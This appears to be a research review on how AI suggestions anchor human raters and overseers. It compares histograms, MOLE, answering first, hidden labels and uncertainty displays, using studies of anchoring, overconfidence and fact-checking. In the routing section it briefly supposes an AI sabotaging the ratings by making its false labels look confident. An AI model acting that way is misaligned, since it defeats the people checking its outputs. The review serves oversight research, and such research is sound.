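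The people who replied in the opposite order point to another explanation. Their histogram means followed this pattern on average:

histogram mean = $215 + 0.47 × stated average

If two people's stated averages were $100 apart, their histogram means would typically be only $47 apart. Someone who stated about $405 would draw a histogram with the same mean, while higher and lower answers moved towards that figure, which is close to the middle of the scale. Once the regression takes the stated average into account, the anchor makes no further difference. So drawing a histogram seems to have roughly halved the differences between people, whether or not the anchor had caused them. (Random error in the stated averages would also lower the 0.47, so the true shrinkage may be weaker.)

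Sensible people could produce this pattern. Someone who thinks most rooms cost about $200 might state $200 as the average, then draw a histogram with a peak at $200 and a long tail to the right. The scale has much more room above $200 than below it, so the histogram's mean will be higher than the average they stated.

For ratings, it matters whether asking for a histogram reduces anchoring in particular or shrinks all differences between scores. Suppose two chatbot answers deserve scores of 40 and 80, and raising the AI's suggestion by 20 points raises a rater's score by 8. If taking the mean of a histogram halves every difference, the two answers will end up 20 points apart, and the same change in the suggestion will raise the score by 4. The AI's influence is then unchanged relative to the difference in quality that the developer wants to measure. Only an experiment with several items of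 known quality could show whether the anchoring effect shrinks more than the differences between items, and the hotel experiment had just one item.

Comparing only stated averages is a fairer way to judge whether drawing made people less anchored. These averages were $189 apart among people who gave them first and $145 apart among people who had already drawn a histogram. That is a 23% reduction, far less than 58%, and given the uncertainty the true reduction could be anywhere from about zero to nearly half. Some of the reduction may also come from the extra time since people saw the anchor, but time alone probably doesn't remove much, since Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues still found anchoring effects in a follow-up that began five days after their experiment.

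Whether a developer benefits from asking for a distribution therefore depends on which number goes into the training data. An AI suggestion may shift the mean of a rater's histogram less than it would shift a verdict. But much of that reduction in anchoring may be lost if raters give a final score after drawing the histogram and the developer trains on that score.

### A second experiment with typed numbers

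*Additional Sessions for “Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions”* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned repeat to test how much the results depended on the drawing tool. People would type a number for each price range, much as they do in the New York Fed's inflation survey. The plan kept the same anchors and five groups but dropped the second reply.

In their journal article, which covers both experiments and 1,467 people in all, Holm and colleagues conclude that anchoring affects means less when people give distributions than when they give single estimates. They also report that when inattentive people typed their distributions, the results were spiky, with the probability concentrated in a few ranges, rather than flat. One would expect this, since the quickest way to complete a form with many boxes is to type 100 in one of them.

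Spikes have no built-in tendency towards $400, so if the anchoring effect were smaller with typed numbers, flat histograms would probably not be the main cause. But careless spikes can also distort the comparison. They would shrink the gap between the groups, as flat histograms do, if people put them in the same places whichever anchor they saw, and widen it if people put them near the anchor. Typed distributions can also have long tails that move the mean towards the middle of the scale. Without a second reply, the repeat couldn't show whether people would still have been anchored when they stated an average.

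A careless rater looks very unsure with one interface and very sure with the other, which may be the more practical lesson for a developer. Before comparing raters' histograms, it would be worth testing whether the raters respond at all to obvious differences between items.

### Choosing between random values

*More-or-Less Elicitation*, or MOLE, is a computerised method that never asks for a number directly. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, designed it partly on the theory that people who have to consider many different values are less likely to fix on one of them. Applied to the quality score, it would work like this:

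1. The program starts with the widest reasonable range, 0 to 100, and shows two random values from it, say 30 and 70.
2. The rater chooses the value that is closer to the right score, then says how sure they are, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).
3. If the rater is certain that 70 is closer, the program rules out everything below the midpoint, 50. Otherwise it keeps the whole range.
4. The program draws two new values from the range that remains, and repeats the process until the rater has made ten comparisons.

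The range left at the end serves as the rater's interval. To get a best guess, the program turns each uncertain choice into a value between the two options. If a rater is 70% sure that 70 is closer than 30, the value is 58, which is 70% of the way from 30 to 70. The program then averages these values, ignoring comparisons between options that the rater later ruled out. This is only a rule of thumb, because a rater who is 70% sure which option is closer may not have a best guess of 58.

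In the paper's first experiment, 31 students estimated how many circles were on a screen. Their MOLE ranges contained the true number about 85% of the time, compared with less than 30% for ranges they gave directly. But the MOLE ranges averaged about 264 wide on a scale from 0 to 400, so they ruled out only about a third of the scale. The best guesses from MOLE were more useful: they had a correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, while guesses from the direct methods had almost none. The first pair of values the program showed had no detectable effect on the final guess, which suggests the method doesn't create anchors of its own.

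In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, Clausen and Welsh (2018) tested the method against an outside anchor. They asked 62 people to predict how many points teams would score in upcoming Australian football matches. Before each prediction, participants considered whether the team would score more or less than a given number between 20 and 300. For five matches they then typed a minimum, a maximum and a best guess, and for another five they used the MOLE. The correlation between the anchors and the best guesses was 0.27 when people typed their answers and 0.02 when they used the MOLE, a statistically significant difference.

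This evidence has one advantage over the hotel experiment, because shrinking every answer towards the middle by the same proportion would not have changed the correlation. However, the MOLE also adds noise by choosing its pairs at random. Someone with no idea of the score would answer "50%" every time, and the program would return the average of ten random midpoints, which would usually be near the middle of the range whatever the anchor. Shrinkage and noise together could therefore hide some of the anchoring, much as flat histograms do.

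The MOLE guesses were also slightly further from the true scores, with an average error of 46 points against 40 for typed answers. Clausen and Welsh attribute this to the much wider ranges from which the program calculates its guesses. The MOLE guesses did follow the differences between the true scores a little better. Still, a developer who needs an accurate score for each answer would not be satisfied with a method that removes the anchor's influence but increases the error.

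The typed answers resemble interval judgments because each included a minimum, a maximum and a best guess. People who gave all three were clearly anchored, especially those who rarely played or watched the sport, so asking for an interval doesn't prevent anchoring. It might still reduce anchoring, but we can't tell from this experiment because no group gave only a best guess.

The MOLE also needs ten choices and up to ten confidence ratings to produce one score, and Welsh and Begg excluded more people for failing to complete it sensibly than with the other methods. It would not work for the bridge sentence, because that sentence is either accurate or not.

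### From unexplained numbers to AI advice

An unexplained number and an AI's suggestion can influence people for different reasons. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues use anchors as a research tool because they give people no information and name no source. When researchers instead try to change beliefs by presenting facts or expert opinions, people's attitudes to the source can affect the results. An AI's label does have a source, usually with some record of accuracy, and it may come with reasons.

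In the hotel experiment, participants had no good reason to move towards the anchor, apart from the suspicion that it might be a hint, so if drawing a histogram made them less anchored, that was an improvement. With AI advice, weakening the pull could make ratings worse. Suppose a rater working alone would give a chatbot's answer 40, the AI suggests 80, and the two are equally reliable, so the rater should settle on 60. If drawing a histogram cut the AI's influence by 58%, the rater would settle on about 48, which is a worse score even though the rater would look more independent.

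To the extent that people follow an AI because they trust it, there is little reason to expect changing the answer format to weaken its influence. A rater who trusts the 85% AI should end up at 35% on the bridge sentence whether the form asks for a verdict or a probability. The students in Zhang's experiment moved towards ChatGPT's answer even though they replied with distributions.

An AI's suggestion may also affect memory and attention in the same way as an arbitrary anchor, and the hotel results are more relevant to that effect. But overseers face harder conditions, because the hotel anchor appeared in a single question, while an AI's label often stays on the screen next to an explanation. The explanation gives the overseer more material that supports the suggestion, which should strengthen the pull if the selective accessibility theory is right.

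Holm and colleagues still think a histogram reduces anchoring because it is unlike the anchor, which was a single number. But many AI judges can report probabilities, and a developer who asks raters for a distribution might show them the AI's distribution too. The suggestion and the reply would then have the same form, and a rater could simply copy the bars. If the difference in form is what reduces anchoring, showing the AI's opinion as a plain label or score would be safer, although the rater would lose useful information about how sure the AI was.

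The two hotel-price experiments varied both the anchor and the format but involved no AI, while Zhang's experiment used AI advice with only one format. To test the proposal, researchers could show raters an AI score of either 70 or 90 for the same chatbot answer, then ask half of each group for a single score and half for a histogram. They would need answers of varied and known quality to distinguish a weaker pull from general shrinkage. They should also ask everyone for a single score at the end, because the anchor's influence reappeared at that step in the hotel experiment.

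## Does drawing a distribution make people doubt the suggested answer?

Drawing a distribution doesn't seem to make people doubt their best guess. In the experiments that measured confidence most carefully, it usually made them slightly more confident in it. Those experiments involved no AI advice, so applying them to a rater who has adopted an AI's answer is an inference.

### The hopeful argument

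A rater who scores a chatbot's answer at 80 because the AI suggested 80 may never consider 30 or 50. To draw a histogram, the rater has to decide how much probability to give each range, including ranges they wouldn't otherwise have considered. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, wrote in 2020 that this task forces people "to broaden their thinking" and to consider that their best guess may be wrong. This is plausible because earlier research found that people become less overconfident when asked for evidence against their own answer.

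The problem Moore hoped to reduce is *overprecision*, which means being surer of an answer than its accuracy warrants. Someone whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time is overprecise. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, compared intervals that people stated directly with intervals calculated from histograms:

| What people estimated | Stated 90% intervals that contained the truth | Histogram 90% intervals that contained the truth |
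|---|---|---|
| The temperature in Pittsburgh a month later (103 people) | 74% | 88% |
| The temperature in Washington a month later (116 people) | 29% | 74% |
| The years in which US presidents were first elected (334 people) | 54% | 77% |

To get an interval from a histogram, the researchers started with the most probable bin and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%, using only part of the last bin when needed. The running example's histogram (5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 20%) would give an interval from about 27 to 100.

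The histogram intervals were wider than the stated ones, at 32°F compared with 24°F for Pittsburgh and 36 years compared with 18 for the presidents. Their midpoints were no closer to the truth, so drawing a histogram didn't improve people's best guesses. The width also depended partly on the number of bins. In the Washington experiment, people who saw 20 bins gave narrower intervals than people who saw ten, because they used more bins but not enough to make up for each bin being narrower.

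One result suggested that drawing changed people's thinking as well as their answers. People who had drawn histograms for eight presidents then stated intervals for eight others, and those intervals averaged 20.8 years wide. The average was 15.6 years among people who stated intervals before drawing anything.

### Measuring everyone's confidence in the same way

Hu and Simmons (2022) pointed out in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that the main comparison used a different measure of confidence for each format. Someone who thinks the score must lie between 60 and 80 may still put a few percent in every other bin because the form shows those bins. The interval calculated from that histogram would be wide even though the person felt no extra doubt.

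Their ten preregistered studies, with more than 11,000 participants in all, measured confidence separately from the drawn distribution. In a typical study, people first gave a best guess, such as how many points a basketball team would score that evening. Some then used sliders to draw a distribution, while a control group skipped this step. Everyone then rated their confidence, from 1 to 9, that the guess was within a few points of the truth, and stated the probability that it was. The researchers expected drawing a distribution to lower both numbers.

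These are the differences between people who drew a distribution and the control group. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

| Study | What people predicted | Confidence rating, from 1 to 9 | Stated probability of being right, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Football scores | +0.58* | +4.3* |
| 3, guessing before drawing | Other people's preferences | +0.34* | +4.2* |
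| 3, guessing after drawing | Other people's preferences | +0.23* | +4.6* |
| 4 | Other people's preferences | +0.04 | −1.0 |
| 5 | Other people's preferences | +0.33* | +4.0* |
| 6 | Football scores | +0.54* | +1.7 |
| 7 | Other people's preferences | +0.25 | +2.8 |
| 8 | Other people's preferences | +0.26* | +2.3 |
| 9 | Basketball scores | +0.44* | +5.4* |
| 10, guessing after drawing | Basketball scores | +0.48* | +5.2* |

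Study 1 had no control group. In it, people who drew a distribution were about as confident as people who stated a 90% interval.

Drawing a distribution raised people's confidence only slightly, but it did so almost every time. Confidence rose even when people drew the distribution before guessing, so the effect doesn't depend on their having already committed to a guess. In Study 5, it rose by about the same amount whether the right answer was nearly obvious (how many people prefer chocolate ice cream to cheese ice cream) or much less obvious (chocolate or vanilla). In Study 2, people could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess. Those who had drawn a distribution were about seven percentage points more likely to bet than the control group, but this difference could easily be chance.

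The extra confidence wasn't justified. In Study 9, the control group gave their guesses a 57% chance of being within five points of the truth, but only 33% were. People who had drawn a distribution gave theirs a 62% chance, and 35% were. In Hu and Simmons's supplementary results, guesses given a higher probability were hardly any more likely to be right, whether or not people had drawn a distribution. The main exception was the set of nearly obvious questions in Study 5. Most of these probabilities would have been very little help to a developer trying to find doubtful labels.

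### Does a wide histogram show doubt?

Some participants in Studies 9 and 10 did a simpler task, ticking every range that might contain the right answer. Others ticked the ranges and then drew a distribution, and 62% of this group in Study 9 and 65% in Study 10 gave some probability to ranges they hadn't ticked a page earlier. Hu and Simmons take this as a sign that people feel obliged to fill in ranges they consider impossible, which would make their intervals artificially wide.

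Alternatively, people may have ticked only the ranges that seemed reasonably likely, then used the sliders to give unusual scores a 1% or 2% chance. If so, their distributions would reflect their beliefs more accurately than their ticks. People answered differently on the two forms, but we can't tell from this difference which answers match their beliefs.

A further study of 1,915 people gives better evidence. Hu and Simmons asked everyone to guess what percentage of respondents would choose a given option. Everyone then stated a 90% interval for the same question, but half drew a distribution first. The intervals calculated from the distributions averaged 39.7 percentage points wide. The intervals the same people stated directly averaged 29.3 points, nearly the same as for people who had drawn nothing (29.5). So drawing a wide distribution didn't lead people to state a wider interval.

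This casts doubt on the carryover that Haran and colleagues reported. The wider intervals in their experiment came from the second half of a 16-question quiz, and people may have become less sure of their history knowledge as they went along. Haran and colleagues checked for this and found that intervals didn't widen within either half, but that check could miss a gradual change. The amount of practice might also matter. People taking the presidents quiz drew eight distributions before they stated any intervals, which is more practice than anyone got in the later study.

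A developer might still prefer the intervals from histograms. If raters are overprecise, a form that makes them spread their probability more widely can bring the recorded intervals closer to the right width, even if the raters feel just as sure as before. In that case, people who read the intervals would be better informed, but the raters would be no more likely to question the AI's answer or check another source.

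### How filling in the bins can strengthen a belief

People put most of the probability close to their own guess. In Study 9, the bin that contained the guess received 47% on average, and that bin and its neighbours together received 83%. Hu and Simmons suggest that people see how little probability they have left for everything else and conclude that their guess was right. Those who put more probability near their guess were also more confident in it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who are already confident will draw narrower distributions.

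The comparison with ticking gives stronger support. People who only ticked the possible ranges looked at the same bins, but their confidence ratings were almost the same as the control group's, 0.09 higher in Study 9 and 0.04 higher in Study 10. Drawing after ticking raised the ratings by 0.43 and 0.29, although the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. So the rise in confidence seems to come from dividing up the probability rather than from looking at the whole range. The contrast is less sharp for stated probabilities, which rose by 2.7 and 1.7 points with ticking alone. Those increases could be chance, but a real effect can't be ruled out.

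Research on *dud alternatives*, options with almost no chance of being right, offers another possible explanation. Adding duds to a list can make the favourite look stronger, because it wins more comparisons. A rater who thinks the quality score is about 80 might find 0–20 and 20–40 so implausible that 80 seems even more likely. However, the original experiments found this effect when people described likelihood in words or placed bets, but not when they gave numbers, so it can't easily explain why stated percentages rose too.

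Other attempts to create doubt also failed. When people gave a second and third guess, their confidence in the first rose by about 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Confidence didn't clearly change when people rated how surprising each range would be. Ticking the possible ranges slightly reduced confidence in Study 8 (by 0.23), but Studies 9 and 10 didn't repeat that result. Considering an alternative may reduce people's confidence only if they find it more plausible than they expected.

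People's own explanations fit this. In two exploratory studies, Hu and Simmons asked 555 people how confident they were before and after drawing a distribution, then asked those whose confidence had changed why. Some who became more confident said the other outcomes now looked unlikely, while some who became less confident said they had noticed possibilities they had overlooked. One person wrote that they lost confidence when they realised "how big the scale was".

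These two studies are also the best evidence that the rise in confidence isn't universal. More than 60% of people gave the same rating both times, and the others moved up and down in roughly equal numbers, so the average hardly changed. Perhaps people wanted to be consistent with the rating they gave a minute earlier, which would hide a small rise. It's also possible that drawing a distribution pushes different people in different directions, and that the balance depends on the question.

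### Why people who know they are unsure draw narrow distributions

People who draw distributions that are too narrow may still know that they are unsure. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) argue in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that people notice their own ignorance but don't know how to include it in the distribution.

Suppose a rater has to predict the score that one expert, picked at random, will give the chatbot's answer. Experts disagree, and the rater thinks their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around the average. The rater is also unsure what the average is, with a standard deviation of 15. If the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, their variances add up:

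√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18

The rater's histogram should have a standard deviation of about 18 points, more than either kind of uncertainty would give alone. The histogram would be too narrow if the rater drew only the disagreement among experts, which gives 10 points, or averaged the standard deviations of the two kinds, which gives 12.5.

In the first of three experiments, Soll and colleagues asked 594 people about quantities such as commuting times, incomes and house prices in particular US cities. Participants gave the relative chances that a randomly chosen person or home would fall into each bin. The researchers told some participants the true median, which showed roughly where to centre the distribution.

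They then measured how concentrated each distribution was, from 0 (equal probability in every bin) to 1 (everything in one bin). They compared this with the concentration of the real distribution and with the concentration that each person's knowledge justified. To calculate the justified concentration, they kept the person's ranking of the bins by likelihood but replaced the stated probabilities with the real frequencies.

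| | Not told the median | Told the median |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration people drew | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Concentration of the real distribution | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Concentration their knowledge justified | 0.21 | 0.27 |

On average across the five topics, people's distributions were only slightly narrower than the real ones, although those for incomes were much narrower. But people should have drawn much wider distributions to allow for error in where they placed the centre. People who learned the median were more accurate, but their distributions were as wide as those of people who didn't know it. In the second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers told participants the most common bin for the first three questions, then stopped telling some of them. People drew slightly wider distributions for the last three questions, but those who had lost this help widened theirs no more than the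 others did.

The third experiment tested whether people connected their ignorance to the probabilities they gave. Its 960 participants had all passed a short maths test. One group estimated what share of people fell into the most common bin, whichever bin that was. The other group chose the bin they thought was most common and gave the probability that a random person would fall into it. This probability should be lower than the first group's estimate, because the chosen bin might not be the most common.

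The two groups gave nearly the same average answer, 42% and 41%. The first figure was almost exactly right, since the most common bin contained 41% of people. But the bins that people chose contained only 28%, so the second group was about 13 points too confident.

Among people who said how confident they were of having the right bin, those with little confidence gave lower probabilities, as they should. But the most confident gave probabilities about 15 points higher than the corresponding estimates in the first group, and even someone certain of having the right bin should only match those estimates. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should combine them.

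A narrow histogram therefore shows that a rater feels sure, but it is much weaker evidence of what the rater knows. If an AI's suggestion makes raters feel they have found the centre of the distribution, they may draw a narrow histogram around it even if the suggestion is bad. The unexplained anchors in the hotel-price experiment also led people to draw narrower histograms, which fits this possibility.

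People are overprecise even when they aren't asked for intervals or histograms. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* inferred how sure people were from how they changed their estimates when overestimates and underestimates were penalised differently. Someone who is unsure should aim low if overestimates are penalised more. People adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given how little they knew.

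### Confidence that comes from agreeing with the advisor

Agreement with an advisor can also make people more confident in an answer. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) reports that when a high-quality advisor largely agrees with people's first opinion, their best guess hardly changes but their confidence rises significantly.

The weight of advice can't detect this. Suppose a rater's best guess for the quality score is 60, and the rater draws the histogram in the first row. The AI then suggests 62, and the rater draws the one in the second row:

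| | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's 62 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| After seeing the AI's 62 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The median is 60 both times, so the weight of advice is (60 − 60) / (62 − 60) = 0, as if the rater had ignored the AI. But the rater now puts 80% on scores between 40 and 80, up from 60%.

Soll, Palley and Rader propose a measure of such changes called the *influence of advice*. It depends on how much the whole distribution changes, so it counts a rise in confidence as well as a move in the best guess. A crude version would add up the probability that moved from one bin to another, which is 20% here. By this kind of measure, advice influences people more than studies of their best guesses suggest.

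Raters are often right to become more confident when the AI agrees with them. If the rater of the bridge sentence is 75% sure it is accurate, and an AI that is right 85% of the time also labels it "accurate", the rater's confidence should rise to 94%, provided the AI didn't rely on the same web pages. But Soll, Palley and Rader warn that people are usually overconfident before they receive any advice, so advice that agrees with them can make them more overconfident.

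It isn't clear that a simple AI label has the same effect. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, participants often left their probability unchanged when the AI agreed with them. People may feel that a label such as "More likely Over 21" supports their estimate less than a specific number close to it would.

### What this implies for an overseer who accepts the AI's answer

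Suppose an AI suggests a quality score of 80 when an expert panel would say 50, and a rater accepts the 80. If the rater treats the 80 like any other best guess, they will draw a histogram with most of its weight near 80 and very little near 50. Hu and Simmons's results suggest that drawing it would make the rater a little more confident in the wrong score. A rater who had already rejected the suggestion would likewise become more confident in their own score. Drawing the histogram would therefore strengthen whatever opinion the rater already had, which helps only if that opinion was right.

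This conclusion is tentative. People may be less attached to a borrowed answer than to their own, and so spread their probability more widely around it. Hu and Simmons think that drawing might reduce confidence on questions where people draw spread-out distributions, which could include scoring a long or ambiguous answer. In the hotel-price experiment, people who had drawn a histogram later stated averages that were somewhat less influenced by the anchor, which hints against the conclusion, although the difference was uncertain.

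The effect may also wear off. In most of Hu and Simmons's studies, the rise in confidence was largest for the first prediction and smaller for later ones. In Study 8, it had disappeared by the fourth. A rater who scores hundreds of answers a week would soon pass that point. The researchers don't know whether people had got used to the task or just stopped paying attention. All the participants were members of the public, and trained raters might respond differently.

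There is even less evidence for yes/no questions. A rater who gives 60% for "accurate" has only one alternative to consider and sees no row of nearly empty bins. The closest test is a supplementary study in which 974 people predicted which of two options most respondents would choose. Those who drew a distribution rated their confidence 0.22 points lower than the control group did, but their stated probabilities and bets showed no clear change. Hu and Simmons attribute these results to confusing questions, and several participants did complain about the instructions. Even so, the results for basketball scores may not hold for the bridge sentence.

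An experiment could test this inference by giving raters AI scores that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Every rater would give a score before anyone drew a histogram, so that drawing could not affect who accepted the AI's score. A randomly chosen half would then draw a histogram. Afterwards, all raters would state the probability that their score was within ten points of the panel's, and could change their score. The inference would be wrong if, among raters who had accepted the AI's score, those who drew a histogram were less confident or abandoned the score more often than those who did not.

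## Does changing what overseers see, or when, work better?

Asking for a distribution changes how the rater replies but leaves the AI's suggestion on the screen. A developer could instead change the screen, for example by hiding the AI's label, showing it only after the rater has answered, or adding a figure for how unsure the AI is. These alternatives have more direct evidence behind them than distributions do, because researchers have tested them with AI advice and, in one study, on realistic rating work. The most successful display in that study showed raters what the AI had found without its conclusion, but it stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

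### Ten versions of a fact-checking screen

Jain and colleagues' fact-checker is a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out relevant quotes, explains whether the quotes support each claim, and labels the sentence. Because the output always has the same parts, the researchers could show raters some of them and hide the rest.

The researchers ran ten experiments with about 72 raters in each, and no one took part in more than one. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The main analysis covers only the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI labeled 60.5% of these correctly, judged by the majority opinion of three specially trained fact-checkers.

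These are the results for five of the ten groups:

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Accuracy when the AI's label was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and label | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
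| Two full outputs arguing for opposite labels | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One of the study's charts puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%. The appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the separate figures for right and wrong labels. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and label did about 15 points better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and about 16 points worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not clearly better. Raters who saw a label and a confidence figure but no reasoning also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes. For raters who saw only the label, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence of a drop is weakest for the situation in the bridge example, where the rater sees only the word "inaccurate".

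Raters who were shown the AI's confidence still followed the AI too often, even though they could see that it was close to guessing. Its confidence was 62% or lower for all 280 sentences, on a scale that starts at 50%, and the instructions explained that this figure was roughly the chance that the AI's rating was right.

Search results with quotes were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's label was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that the quotes came word for word from web pages, so raters could judge them directly. But Jain and colleagues point out that the quotes may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, the raters weren't resisting bad evidence, and misleading quotes could still have led them to the wrong answer.

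Other research also suggests the kind of explanation matters. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023) argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and finds that explanations reduce over-reliance in some situations. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated house prices with an AI's help. A standard explanation, which showed how much each feature of a house contributed to the AI's estimate, tended to bring people's answers closer to the AI's. Adding an explanation designed to highlight information people were not already using did not increase anchoring.

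A bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with a bonus, equal to the hourly rate, for raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the reasoning and label still did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

All these raters chose a label rather than giving a probability. The screen also included a four-point confidence question, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the researchers left the answers out of their analysis. The study therefore can't show whether asking for a distribution would have reduced anchoring among the raters who saw the AI's label.

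### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

The 280 sentences come from a method that Jain and colleagues call *confidence-based hybridization*. If the AI's confidence is above a threshold, the developer accepts its label. Otherwise, people rate the sentence. The accuracy of the whole system is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (share kept by the AI × AI's accuracy there) + (share sent to people × people's accuracy there)

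With the threshold at 0.62, people rate 14.6% of the sentences. The AI is right about 92.4% of the time on the rest, and a majority vote of unassisted people is right 71.3% of the time on theirs:

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%

The AI alone scored 87.7%. When people had the search results and quotes, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the sentences they rated, and the whole system reached 91.3%. Perfect human raters would have brought the system to only about 93.5%, because the AI also made about 125 mistakes on sentences that no person would see. A developer worried about an AI sabotaging the ratings can't rely on this method alone, since the AI could make its false labels look confident.

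The gains may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so it might do less well on new ones. The 91.3% came from a later experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the two-point gain over unassisted people could be due to practice.

Routing affects the anchoring problem because it sends people the sentences on which the AI's label is least informative. If a rater is 75% sure that the bridge sentence is accurate, and an AI that is right 60.5% of the time labels it "inaccurate", the rater's confidence should fall only to about 66%. Hiding the label therefore loses little information and avoids the risk of a much larger drop.

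### What happened when the raters improved

In a third wave of experiments, raters from the same pool had more experience. Without assistance, they labelled 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, they got 74.1% right, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

The search results and quotes no longer helped these raters. The fullest display, with reasoning, labels and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The researchers then combined people's majority votes with the AI's confident labels. This combination scored 90.3% with unassisted people, 90.5% with people shown the quotes and 88.9% with people shown the fullest display.

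Better raters benefit less from an unreliable AI because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct and have more right answers that it could lead them to change. A company's permanent raters probably resemble this third wave more than the earlier ones. The company would have to keep comparing assisted and unassisted raters, since a display that helps new recruits could later make the same people less accurate.

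### Answering before the AI's label appears

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts people before they can accept a suggestion without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such steps with ordinary AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

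Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. The others met one of the three forcing steps: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covers 199 people, and these are the results for identifying the ingredient:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing steps |
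|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI, when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them. But overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the steps, so the steps must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Given that one suggestion in four was wrong, the table implies that when the AI was right, people got about 67% of meals right with a forcing step and 72% with immediate advice. So the steps seem to have made people follow the AI less in general, as well as helping them catch its mistakes.

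The study found no significant differences between the three forcing steps, so it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking. It is also unclear how much participants disliked the steps. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports, citing Buçinca, that they did dislike them, but the average ratings for wanting to use the system often were 3.62 out of 5 with forcing steps and 3.78 with immediate advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The same article says that people who already tended to reason carefully benefited most.

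*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) isolates the effect of answering first, although it tests a different kind of reliance. In the experiment, 130 people tried two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. The group without AI got 33.0% right. The group that could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right, and the group that had the chance to answer before the same questions became available got 66.7% right.

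ChatGPT's replies were always correct. People in the group that could answer first got 38.5% right on their own, then used about twice as many of the prepared questions as people who had the AI from the start (1.33 per person compared with 0.63). This is some evidence against the worry that people who commit to an answer will ignore good advice. However, the study can't show whether answering first would have protected anyone from bad advice, and it used only two puzzles, which is very different from the hundreds of ratings an overseer might make.

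Answering first doesn't eliminate the AI's influence either. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists first judged every image alone, and their average weight of advice was still 0.51.

Another reason to delay the AI's label is that people may stop reporting doubt once they have seen it. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 1% only to 7%. A developer who wants to know which sentences a rater finds difficult would do better to ask before showing the label.

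The other reason is that an early anchor may affect how people read what comes next. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after the background information for an estimate. Their estimates stayed closer to the number when it came first. On average, they were 0.51 times as far from it as the true value was, compared with 0.68 times when the number came after the information. The anchors weren't AI advice, but the result suggests that a rater should at least read the sentence and search the web before seeing the label, even if the form doesn't ask for a first answer.

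Even if overseers who answer before seeing the AI's label are just as anchored by it afterwards, their first answer gives the developer one judgment that the label can't have influenced, which avoids counting the label twice.

### Showing how unsure the AI is

Showing raters the AI's uncertainty might help if they follow it too closely because its suggestions look certain. Experiments have produced mixed results, partly because some compare wide ranges with narrow ones and others compare a range with no range.

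Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, made the first kind of comparison. They distinguished *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation in the thing being predicted, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the AI's knowledge. When an AI predicts house prices, for example, there may be aleatoric uncertainty because similar houses sell for different prices, and epistemic uncertainty because the AI has seen too few houses of that type.

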